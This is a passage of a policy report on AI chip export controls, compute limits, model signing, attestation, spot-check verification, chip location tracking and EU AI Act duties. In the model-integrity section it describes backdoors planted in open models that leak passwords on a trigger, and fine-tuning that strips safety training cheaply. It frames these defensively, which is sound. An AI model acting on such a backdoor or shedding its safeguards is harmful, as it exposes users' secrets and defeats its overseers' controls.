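In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The wording left it unclear whether Chinese companies could still rent time on chips abroad, and many apparently did. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centres and is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China.

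BIS responded on November 16, 2026 with a 132-page rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. Its main new provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres. It applies if the exporter knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies from listed countries, as quoted by the National Law Review. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US government's measure of chip power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips concerned. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

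The restrictions reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cover data centres in any foreign country, and whether they apply depends on where the customers come from. Johnson incorrectly describes them as covering data centres in embargoed countries. They do not apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips installed there are not exported.

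An exporter cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask who the customers are. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects exporters to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

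The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter may need a licence even if the data centre's customer is from an unlisted country, if that customer trains models for a company from a listed country or provides models to it. Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the rule if the sites are linked, physically or digitally, and work as a single pool. Sites that share no work appear to count separately. Separate sites are of little use for training one large model, which needs closely connected chips, but they could let a company run many independent agents.

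A data centre that starts providing prohibited access after the chips are delivered needs authorisation, even if it had no part in importing them. One that already gave companies from listed countries access above the limit has 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence. The only exception is for computing used solely to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops do, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

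BIS also says that the 2023 rule already covered exports to a data centre where a company from a listed country used more than half of the computing power, and it wants past violators to report themselves. Many companies had read the old rule differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to treat providing computing capacity as a service outside its export rules. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule. The duties on companies that ship chips seem more clearly within its authority than those on foreign companies that only rent them out, because BIS has always controlled shipments.

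### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The formula for a chip's TPP is

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The chip figures below come from the National Law Review, and the last column is calculated from them.

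| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | One eight-chip server as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.4% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.6% |

A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. It has about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the limit. A foreign data centre could give a Chinese company 94 such servers, each running its own copy of the model, without reaching the limit. Even Kimi K3, which needs at least twenty 80 GB chips, would use less than 3% of the limit.

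WilmerHale nevertheless calls the limit notably low, and it is low for the data-centre business. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The right comparison depends on the limit's purpose. The new rule's stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models, and it does not target a single private copy of a finished model.

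Power use is a poor guide to who has reached the limit. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site could power about 7,000 of them, roughly nine times the limit. An eight-chip server would draw around 11 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car.

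### What large numbers of chips make possible

The case for controlling chips is that some dangerous uses need many of them. Retraining is the clearest example. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per active weight for every token. Suppose a company wants to teach a model new abilities by training it on a trillion more tokens, and the model uses 55 billion weights per token, as Amazon's Ergo does. The work comes to

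6 × 55 billion × 1 trillion = 3.3 × 10^23 operations

A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed would finish in about 13 days. One eight-chip server would need more than three years, and it would lack the memory for ordinary training of a model that size. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing. Chip controls can therefore make it hard to add substantial new abilities to a large model, but they do little to protect the safeguards it came with.

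The November limit applies to the computing power available at any one time, so a company can stay below it and still do a large amount of computation by training for longer. A year's training on 757 H100s at the same speed would take about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

Running many agents at once also takes many chips. The number of servers is roughly

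agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ tokens per second from each server

If 10,000 agents each write 30 tokens a second and each server can produce 3,000, the agents need 100 servers. At eight H100s per server, that is 800 chips, slightly above the limit. These speeds are illustrative. If better software or a smaller model raised each server's output to 15,000 tokens a second, 20 servers would be enough. A limit in TPP therefore allows more agents each year as running a model becomes cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

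The scale argument looks weaker for hacking. In the October 2026 espionage campaign that used ARTEX, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and one intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per active weight. A server with eight H100s, running a model like Ergo at 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, could read that many tokens in about nine hours. If every target had required as many tokens, the campaign would have needed about seven servers, or 56 chips.

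This is a rough estimate. It leaves out the text the model wrote, which takes longer per token, and the extra work of handling long documents. But agents often resend the same text, and a server can reduce the work by reusing earlier results. Even ten times as many servers would stay below the November limit. A campaign against 200 organisations is large for espionage, but it needs little computing power compared with what a data centre has.

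### Smuggling, gaming cards and other ways around

Smuggling is the best-documented way around chip controls. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that comes to about 5,300 chips, or seven times the November limit. The case shows that investigators can find a large operation, but this one moved thousands of chips before they did, and a buyer who wants only eight needs a much smaller one.

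Megaspeed may turn out to be a bigger case. Johnson cites reports that the company made $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA and that some of the chips may have gone to China, though this is unproven. If they did, they were diverted through a customer that NVIDIA knew well, so basic identity checks would not have prevented it.

Second-hand chips are harder to track because the original seller's records end with the first buyer. Data centres replace their equipment every few years, and an older chip can still run a new model if it has enough memory. US export rules cover many resales abroad, but officials can enforce them only if they learn of the resale. A resale inside the United States is not an export. A register of owners and chips that report their own location would help, but neither would account for chips already in circulation.

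Gaming cards let users avoid data-centre chips. Sixteen 32 GB RTX 5090s have just enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, not counting the working memory needed to run it, and would have cost about $40,000 at 2025 prices. Such a machine would be slow and awkward to set up, but a small company or a determined hobbyist could build one. Governments could require checks on everyone who buys a powerful gaming card, but most of those buyers would be gamers.

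Smaller models are also improving. If models that run on a single gaming card stay less than two years behind the frontier, an ability that needs a controlled server today will need only a gaming card within two years. Controls on chips can delay the spread of that ability, but they cannot keep it scarce for long. Defenders can use the delay to fix software or screen suppliers' customers.

Home machines can also work together over the internet, which suits some jobs much better than others. A thousand PCs can run a thousand separate agents on small models, because each agent needs only its own machine. Running one large model across many PCs is much slower, because every new token has to pass through each machine that holds part of the model. If a trillion-parameter model is split across sixteen machines and each step between them takes 30 milliseconds, the connections alone add about half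 a second per token, which limits output to about two tokens a second. That may be acceptable for a job left running overnight. Training a large model this way is even harder, because the machines must exchange far more data.

Chip controls, like takedowns, can push people towards places that officials cannot audit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who expect people without the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones. People are most likely to move to unaudited places when they have no good lawful alternative, so the paper proposes cheap access to monitored cloud services. Large training projects would struggle to move, because few companies can hide thousands of chips from suppliers and electricity companies and still keep the chips busy enough to pay for themselves.

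### Which users the controls reach

Limits on chips and rented computing are easiest to enforce against large companies, which need hundreds or thousands of chips in one place, expect to buy more next year, and have banks and auditors who ask about legal risks. A data centre in Malaysia that depends on American chips has good reason to turn away a Chinese customer that would put it over the limit. Much of the burden falls on lawful businesses. For example, a supplier may refuse to sell to a small data centre that cannot trace its customers' owners, even if none of them comes from a listed country.

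Controls can limit how much computing a rival state builds up. They affect training and large services more than espionage, because an intelligence agency that needs 56 chips can get them. China can also use chips of its own design, although the November rule makes it harder to have them manufactured abroad. Friendly states' access depends partly on diplomacy. In July 2026, BIS cleared the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a licence, in line with an AI cooperation framework that the Emirates and the United States had signed in May 2025. The November rule keeps an exception for preapproved buyers but requires licences for other sales to the Emirates.

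A rental firm might notice a criminal group that pays with a stolen card or hides its identity. But the November rule depends on where a customer's owners are based, so a gang from an unlisted country could rent eight chips without triggering it. Catching such a gang would require identity checks on small orders everywhere, including in the United States, and some way of judging a customer's purpose. Most customers who rent a single server are probably researchers, students and small companies, so the firm would mainly be checking innocent people. A gang with $40,000 could also avoid these checks by buying gaming cards.

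Chip controls hardly affect individuals. Someone who already owns a gaming card can download a 32-billion-parameter model and run it at home without a licence, and no seller has another chance to ask about the intended use.

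## Running and verifying checks on a privately owned machine

The owner of a private machine decides which checks run on it. A hospital may want filters and logs because it is responsible for its patients. It may also have to prove to a regulator that the filters are on, which is harder than running them because the regulator cannot see the server. Someone planning harm will switch the filters off, and then only a restriction in the hardware could limit what the model does on that machine.

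### Setting up checks that work

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories, such as data protection and bias, and 30 narrower types. For downloaded models, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should confirm where a file came from before they test what the model does.

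A developer can sign a model so that anyone who downloads it can check whether its files have changed. The developer computes a hash of each file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with a copy can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the developer's public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced a common format for these signatures with the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its own catalogue.

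A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with a particular key signed them, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The format allows self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name, so the hospital should get the developer's public key from a source it already trusts. Quantisation compresses a model and changes its hashes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The hospital can compress a signed original itself or rely on whoever made the compressed copy. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

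The hospital should check the signature before it loads the model, because some model files use Pickle, a format that can run hidden code as soon as a program opens the file. Researchers at the security firm F5 warn that a model hub's scans do not guarantee that a file is safe. Formats such as safetensors avoid this danger because they store only numbers and text.

Testing cannot replace the signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The security company ProjectDiscovery showed why by hiding a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. The altered model handed over a project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared. If a trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible triggers, and trying them all at a million per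 second would take about three million years. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

A signature would expose changes like these only if someone made them after the developer signed the file. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to look for a backdoor that was already there.

The hospital should then test the model on the job it will do, such as summarising patients' notes. It should test the compressed version it plans to use, with its own instructions and adapters, because Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression and fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without hurting performance. Good results on a general safety test are only weak evidence that the model won't leave a drug allergy out of a summary.

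Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend surrounding the model with filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access and request rates, and human oversight. A company can update these controls in hours, whereas a developer may take much longer to retrain a model and distribute new weights. Limits on tools are especially useful because they still work when the model misbehaves. A backdoored model can only hand over passwords that it can read, so the hospital should give the model access to only the files it needs for a task. Logs should record each request, answer and use of a tool, along with the model's hash. They are safest on a separate machine where neither the model nor its everyday users can delete them.

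Any change to the model, its adapters or the program that runs it calls for new checks. Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise watching for new variants of the model, changes to the site that distributes it and newly reported flaws. Many owners will probably neglect this, judging by how few of the exposed Ollama machines received security fixes.

### Proving to an outsider what is running

Suppose a hospital has promised a regulator that it runs one approved model behind a filter. It could show the regulator a signed file while running a different one. Proof that it kept its promise has to connect the signed file to the software running on the machine, and that software to the answers staff receive.

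The first link is measured start-up. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it. A security chip adds each hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

The owner can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value. Changing any program in the sequence changes the final record. The last program can check the weights the same way before loading them.

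Remote attestation lets the regulator check this record from a distance. The regulator sends the machine a random number, and the security chip signs the number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the value the approved software should produce. Because the number is new each time, the hospital cannot reuse an old reply.

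NVIDIA sells data-centre chips that can do part of this. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors large groups of chips, collects measurements from each chip and signs them with a certificate on the chip. According to NVIDIA, a second service compares the measurements with reference values that the company creates when it builds the chip's firmware (its built-in software), then returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on request. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

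Passing the check shows that the graphics chip is genuine and has the expected firmware and settings, but it does not identify the model. To identify the model, the server's main processor must also measure the software that loads the weights and applies the filter. The regulator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which issues the certificates and, in NVIDIA's service, supplies the reference values and decides whether the chip passes.

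Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. The hospital could attest one server and run an unapproved model on another, so the regulator needs a list of the hospital's machines and a way to check that the list is complete.

Attestation proves which software is running, and protected logs extend that proof to the software's answers. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the hospital sends the latest hash to the regulator each evening, it cannot later rewrite that day's log without being caught. The hash reveals nothing useful about the patients. But an owner could still keep a request from being logged at all, unless attested software handles every request and writes the log.

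### Spot checks on recorded answers

The regulator can now choose entries at random and run the approved model on the same requests. If the recorded answers came from another model, some will not match the approved model's.

If a fraction *f* of the answers came from another model, the probability that *n* random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of answers from another model and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the substituted answers are:

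| Share of answers from another model | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so a hospital with ten million recorded answers needs no more checks than one with a hundred thousand. The hospital must finalize the log before it learns which entries the regulator will choose, because otherwise it could correct those entries before they are checked.

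Spot checks are much better at finding a routine substitution than a single dangerous request. If one answer in 10,000 came from another model, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of including such an answer. A regulator that finds nothing wrong in 300 checks can be fairly confident that the hospital does not regularly use another model, but it has learned little about rare misuse and nothing about unlogged answers.

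The formula also assumes that a rerun always detects a different model, but two models may give the same answer to a simple question. If a rerun detects a substitute only half the time, *f* in the formula falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting at least one substitution. The regulator would need 598 checks to get back to 95%.

The approved model can also fail to reproduce its own answer. Software often picks tokens partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two runs can diverge after a few words. A more reliable test is to give the approved model the recorded answer and calculate the probability it assigns to each token. An answer from the same model should score well throughout, apart from small differences in rounding. The regulator should first measure how often genuine answers fail this test, since even a 1% error rate would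 produce about three false alarms in 300 checks.

Scoring answers this way costs little because a model reads text much faster than it writes. If each request and its answer total 2,000 tokens, an eight-chip H100 server running a model the size of Ergo could read all 300 pairs in about 14 seconds, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for the ARTEX campaign. Loading the model would take longer than the check. The server costs $24 an hour at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, so the main expense is likely to be staff time.

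Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the chosen entries may contain patients' details. The regulator could run the comparison on an attested machine inside the hospital and take away only the number of mismatches.

### Cryptographic proofs and inspections

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that an answer came from particular weights without anyone rerunning the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner's machine then produces an answer and a mathematical proof that the committed weights generate it from the request. The regulator can check the proof quickly, and some designs also keep the request secret. The main advantage over attestation is that the regulator does not have to trust the chip.

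However, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. If it took 10,000 times as much, proving every answer would require 10,000 servers to keep up with one server producing answers. Proving the 300 sampled answers would take the eight-chip server about 39 hours and cost around $930 at the same assumed rent. The factor of 10,000 is only an illustration, and the actual factor varies widely between methods and models, but the example suggests that proofs are more practical for a small sample or a few important decisions than for everyday use. Proofs also don't cover requests for which the owner never produced one.

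An on-site inspection can find machines that the owner left off the list. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and compare both with purchase records. They can't tell by looking at a server which model it ran last week, so they also need the logs and attestation.

The cost of inspecting chips depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If a visit costs $5,000, inspecting a data centre with 10,000 chips costs 50 cents per chip, while inspecting an office with eight costs $625 per chip. Regular inspections are therefore poorly suited to private hardware, which is spread over many small sites.

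| Method | What it can show | What the outsider has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which software the machine loaded | The chip's manufacturer and the hardware | Newer equipment |
| Spot checks | Whether recorded answers match the approved model | That the log is complete | Staff time |
| Cryptographic proof | That one answer came from particular weights | The mathematics and the program that checks it | Computing |
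| Inspection | Which machines are at a site | The inspectors and their access | Travel and staff |

For an organisation like the hospital, the best value seems to be attestation with spot checks and an occasional visit to look for undeclared machines. All of this requires the owner to cooperate. A regulator can make cooperation a condition of a licence or contract, but only for owners it knows about.

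### Chips that report their location

An owner might refuse checks, so officials could try to have some built into the chip before it is sold. The most developed proposals are for checking location, because the US government wants to find chips that smugglers have diverted to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from detected cases.

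Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues had assessed five ways to check where a chip is: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software and calculating its position from signals. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one kind of signal, the ping, met all four criteria.

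In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with its own key so another machine can't answer in its place.

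An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

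CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up, because a ping cannot show why a chip has stopped responding. If 500 chips in a group of 100,000 were diverted and stopped responding, while another 5,000 were broken or switched off, only about 9% of the unresponsive chips would be diverted, and someone would have to find out which ones.

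The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also favours timing replies. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS judges that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap, and recommends combining it with a central register of chips.

However, a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases, and it would not show whether the chip was running an approved model or one without safeguards.

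### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not passed it as of early December 2026. The bill dates from May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have since agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on December 3. The Act is now likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

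The Act leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists pings, periodic on-site audits, certifications by American-headquartered companies that keep control of the chips, and other methods the department may approve. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepts inventory software alone, it will be relying on a method that CSET's researchers found insufficiently secure.

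The audits could also be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March 2026 text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. The same text gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. That looks achievable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that could be in place in about a year.

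In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not comment.

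On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NVIDIA said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that staff would continue to visit customers' sites.

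Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The requirement does not cover a company that buys chips for its own use. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest Hopper chips, so it offers weaker evidence about the H100s and H200s involved in the $160 million smuggling case.

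### Licences and chips that refuse work

Other proposals would let a chip limit what its owner does. With a renewable licence, the chip works for a fixed time or number of operations and then needs a new code signed by the licence issuer. A stolen chip with a 30-day licence would be useful for at most 30 days. The issuer could also refuse to renew the licence of an owner who rejects inspections.

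A short licence gives the issuer more control, but a fault at the issuer could then stop thousands of lawful machines. A hospital could not accept that risk without a generous grace period, which would also help a thief. A ship or laboratory without an internet connection could load its codes from a memory stick, though this would be somewhat inconvenient.

A chip could also restrict unapproved work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses FlexHEG, a proposal for building such controls into chips, and suggests limiting how much computing a chip does for programs that have not been attested. The paper presents these limits as a defence against people who remove a model's safeguards and against large-scale misuse in biology and hacking.

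Like the US limit of November 2026, however, such limits would do little to stop people from removing a model's refusals. The same paper cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who undermined a hosted model's safety training with ten examples for under $0.20. If similar fine-tuning of a model the size of Ergo involves processing 50,000 tokens, it takes about 1.7 × 10^16 operations by the rule used earlier for retraining. The eight-chip H100 machine performs that many in about four seconds when reading 150,000 tokens of ordinary text. A limit low enough to prevent the fine-tuning would also prevent normal use.

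The chip could instead run only models on an approved list. Someone would have to assess each candidate for the list, and Hugging Face alone had more than 2 million model pages in October 2025. Any fine-tuned or newly compressed model would need new approval because its hash would change. Large companies could manage this for a few models, but researchers and small firms, who often use open-weight models because they can change them, would lose much of that benefit.

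### Objections and proposed safeguards

Existing chips are the most immediate difficulty. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, exporters may have until December 2027 to comply, and chips sold before then could remain in use into the 2030s. Software could add location checks to some older chips, but their owners would have to install it. Licences and refusals would have to be much harder to remove than location checks, which probably means building them into new chips. Controls on new chips therefore take years to have much effect, and old chips become more valuable to anyone who wants to avoid those controls.

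Owners also have physical access to the chip. A manufacturer can make tampering difficult and ensure that it leaves signs for inspectors to find, but an owner with enough time, money and skill may still succeed. A state laboratory is much more likely to succeed than a small company. Owners can also disconnect a chip, which defeats a ping but does not extend a licence. Tamper protection only has to hold until an inspector notices that something is wrong, but this works only if the country lets inspectors in.

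Governments could also abuse the power. Critics compare chip tracking with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let officials read private messages. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a good answer for location checks, which reveal where a chip is but not what its owner types. It does not answer the objection to renewable licences, because a government that controlled them could shut down a newspaper's private model, much as the US government forced Anthropic's hosted models offline in June 2026.

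The scope of a limited monitoring system may also expand. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence was optional when the company introduced it in 2025, and Converge Digest reported NVIDIA's assurance that it contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. About a year later, NVIDIA required some customers to use it as proof of location. The software still only reads data and cannot change how a chip works, so the assurance about kill switches remains true. But owners have reason to doubt that any particular limit on such a system will be permanent.

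Hackers could also misuse a control. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) describes chip tracking as building an "attack surface", meaning more places where an intruder could get in. The risk depends on what the control can do. An intruder in a location service could learn where chips are, which is serious for a military site, while one in a licence service might be able to turn the chips off.

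Foreign buyers may object for similar reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology. A hospital in Brazil might reasonably hesitate to depend on a chip that US officials could disable, and chipmakers in other countries could advertise products without that feature.

Several safeguards would reduce these dangers. NVIDIA has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines, so owners can see what it collects. A law could limit the chip to reporting its location and forbid any means of switching it off. For stronger controls, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes approval by several countries, along with the audits and expiry dates described earlier. A chip could enforce the approval requirement by accepting a restriction only with signatures from, for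 example, three of five governments. This would work only if changes to the chip's firmware needed the same signatures. Otherwise the manufacturer, or a government with power over it, could rewrite the rule alone.

None of the current measures covers a person with a gaming PC at home. Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre chips, and the Chip Security Act would not apply to a graphics card bought and used within the United States.

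## Legal duties of publishers, hosts, owners and users

AI laws put most duties on the company that publishes a model, fewer on people who modify, distribute or host it, and very few on people who run it. Someone who downloads a model to use at home has almost no duties under these laws, although criminal law still applies to whatever they do with it.

### Publishers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider", wherever the company is based and even if it gives the model away.

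*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, exempts providers of open-source models from some of their duties. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Required |
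| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

A regulator can download an exempt model and test it, but the developer does not have to keep a technical record for the regulator to consult.

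Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. The guidelines list terms that disqualify a model, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement that companies with many users get a separate licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence has such a requirement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Alibaba's limits on commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model would probably disqualify that model too.

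Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to meet the licence conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

A publisher can check who users are before they download a model and still keep the exemption. The Commission accepts this and other reasonable security measures, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The publisher can collect personal data only for the model's security. If it also used the data for marketing, the Commission would treat this as a form of payment, and the exemption would no longer apply. The licence can also forbid particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate to the risk.

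### Open-weight models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training ends. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026. Those models would lose the exemption whatever their licence.

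Counting operations can understate the ability of mixture-of-experts models, because only their active weights add to the count. By the rule used earlier for training, a model like Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active weights, reaches 10^25 operations after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 30 trillion tokens

A trillion-parameter model of this design trained on 20 trillion tokens could therefore stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

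A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This route could suit developers of open-weight models, since their models usually trail the closed frontier by some months and the Commission expects the bar to rise as the frontier moves. Like Tse and colleagues' testing tiers, it has the weakness of becoming more lenient as the frontier moves. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, and the duties continue while it considers the provider's arguments.

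Since August 2, 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall would not reach downloaded copies, so the Commission can achieve more by acting before publication.

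Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on August 5, 2025.

The guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could reject any of the tests described here, including the one for people who modify models.

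### Publishers under American law

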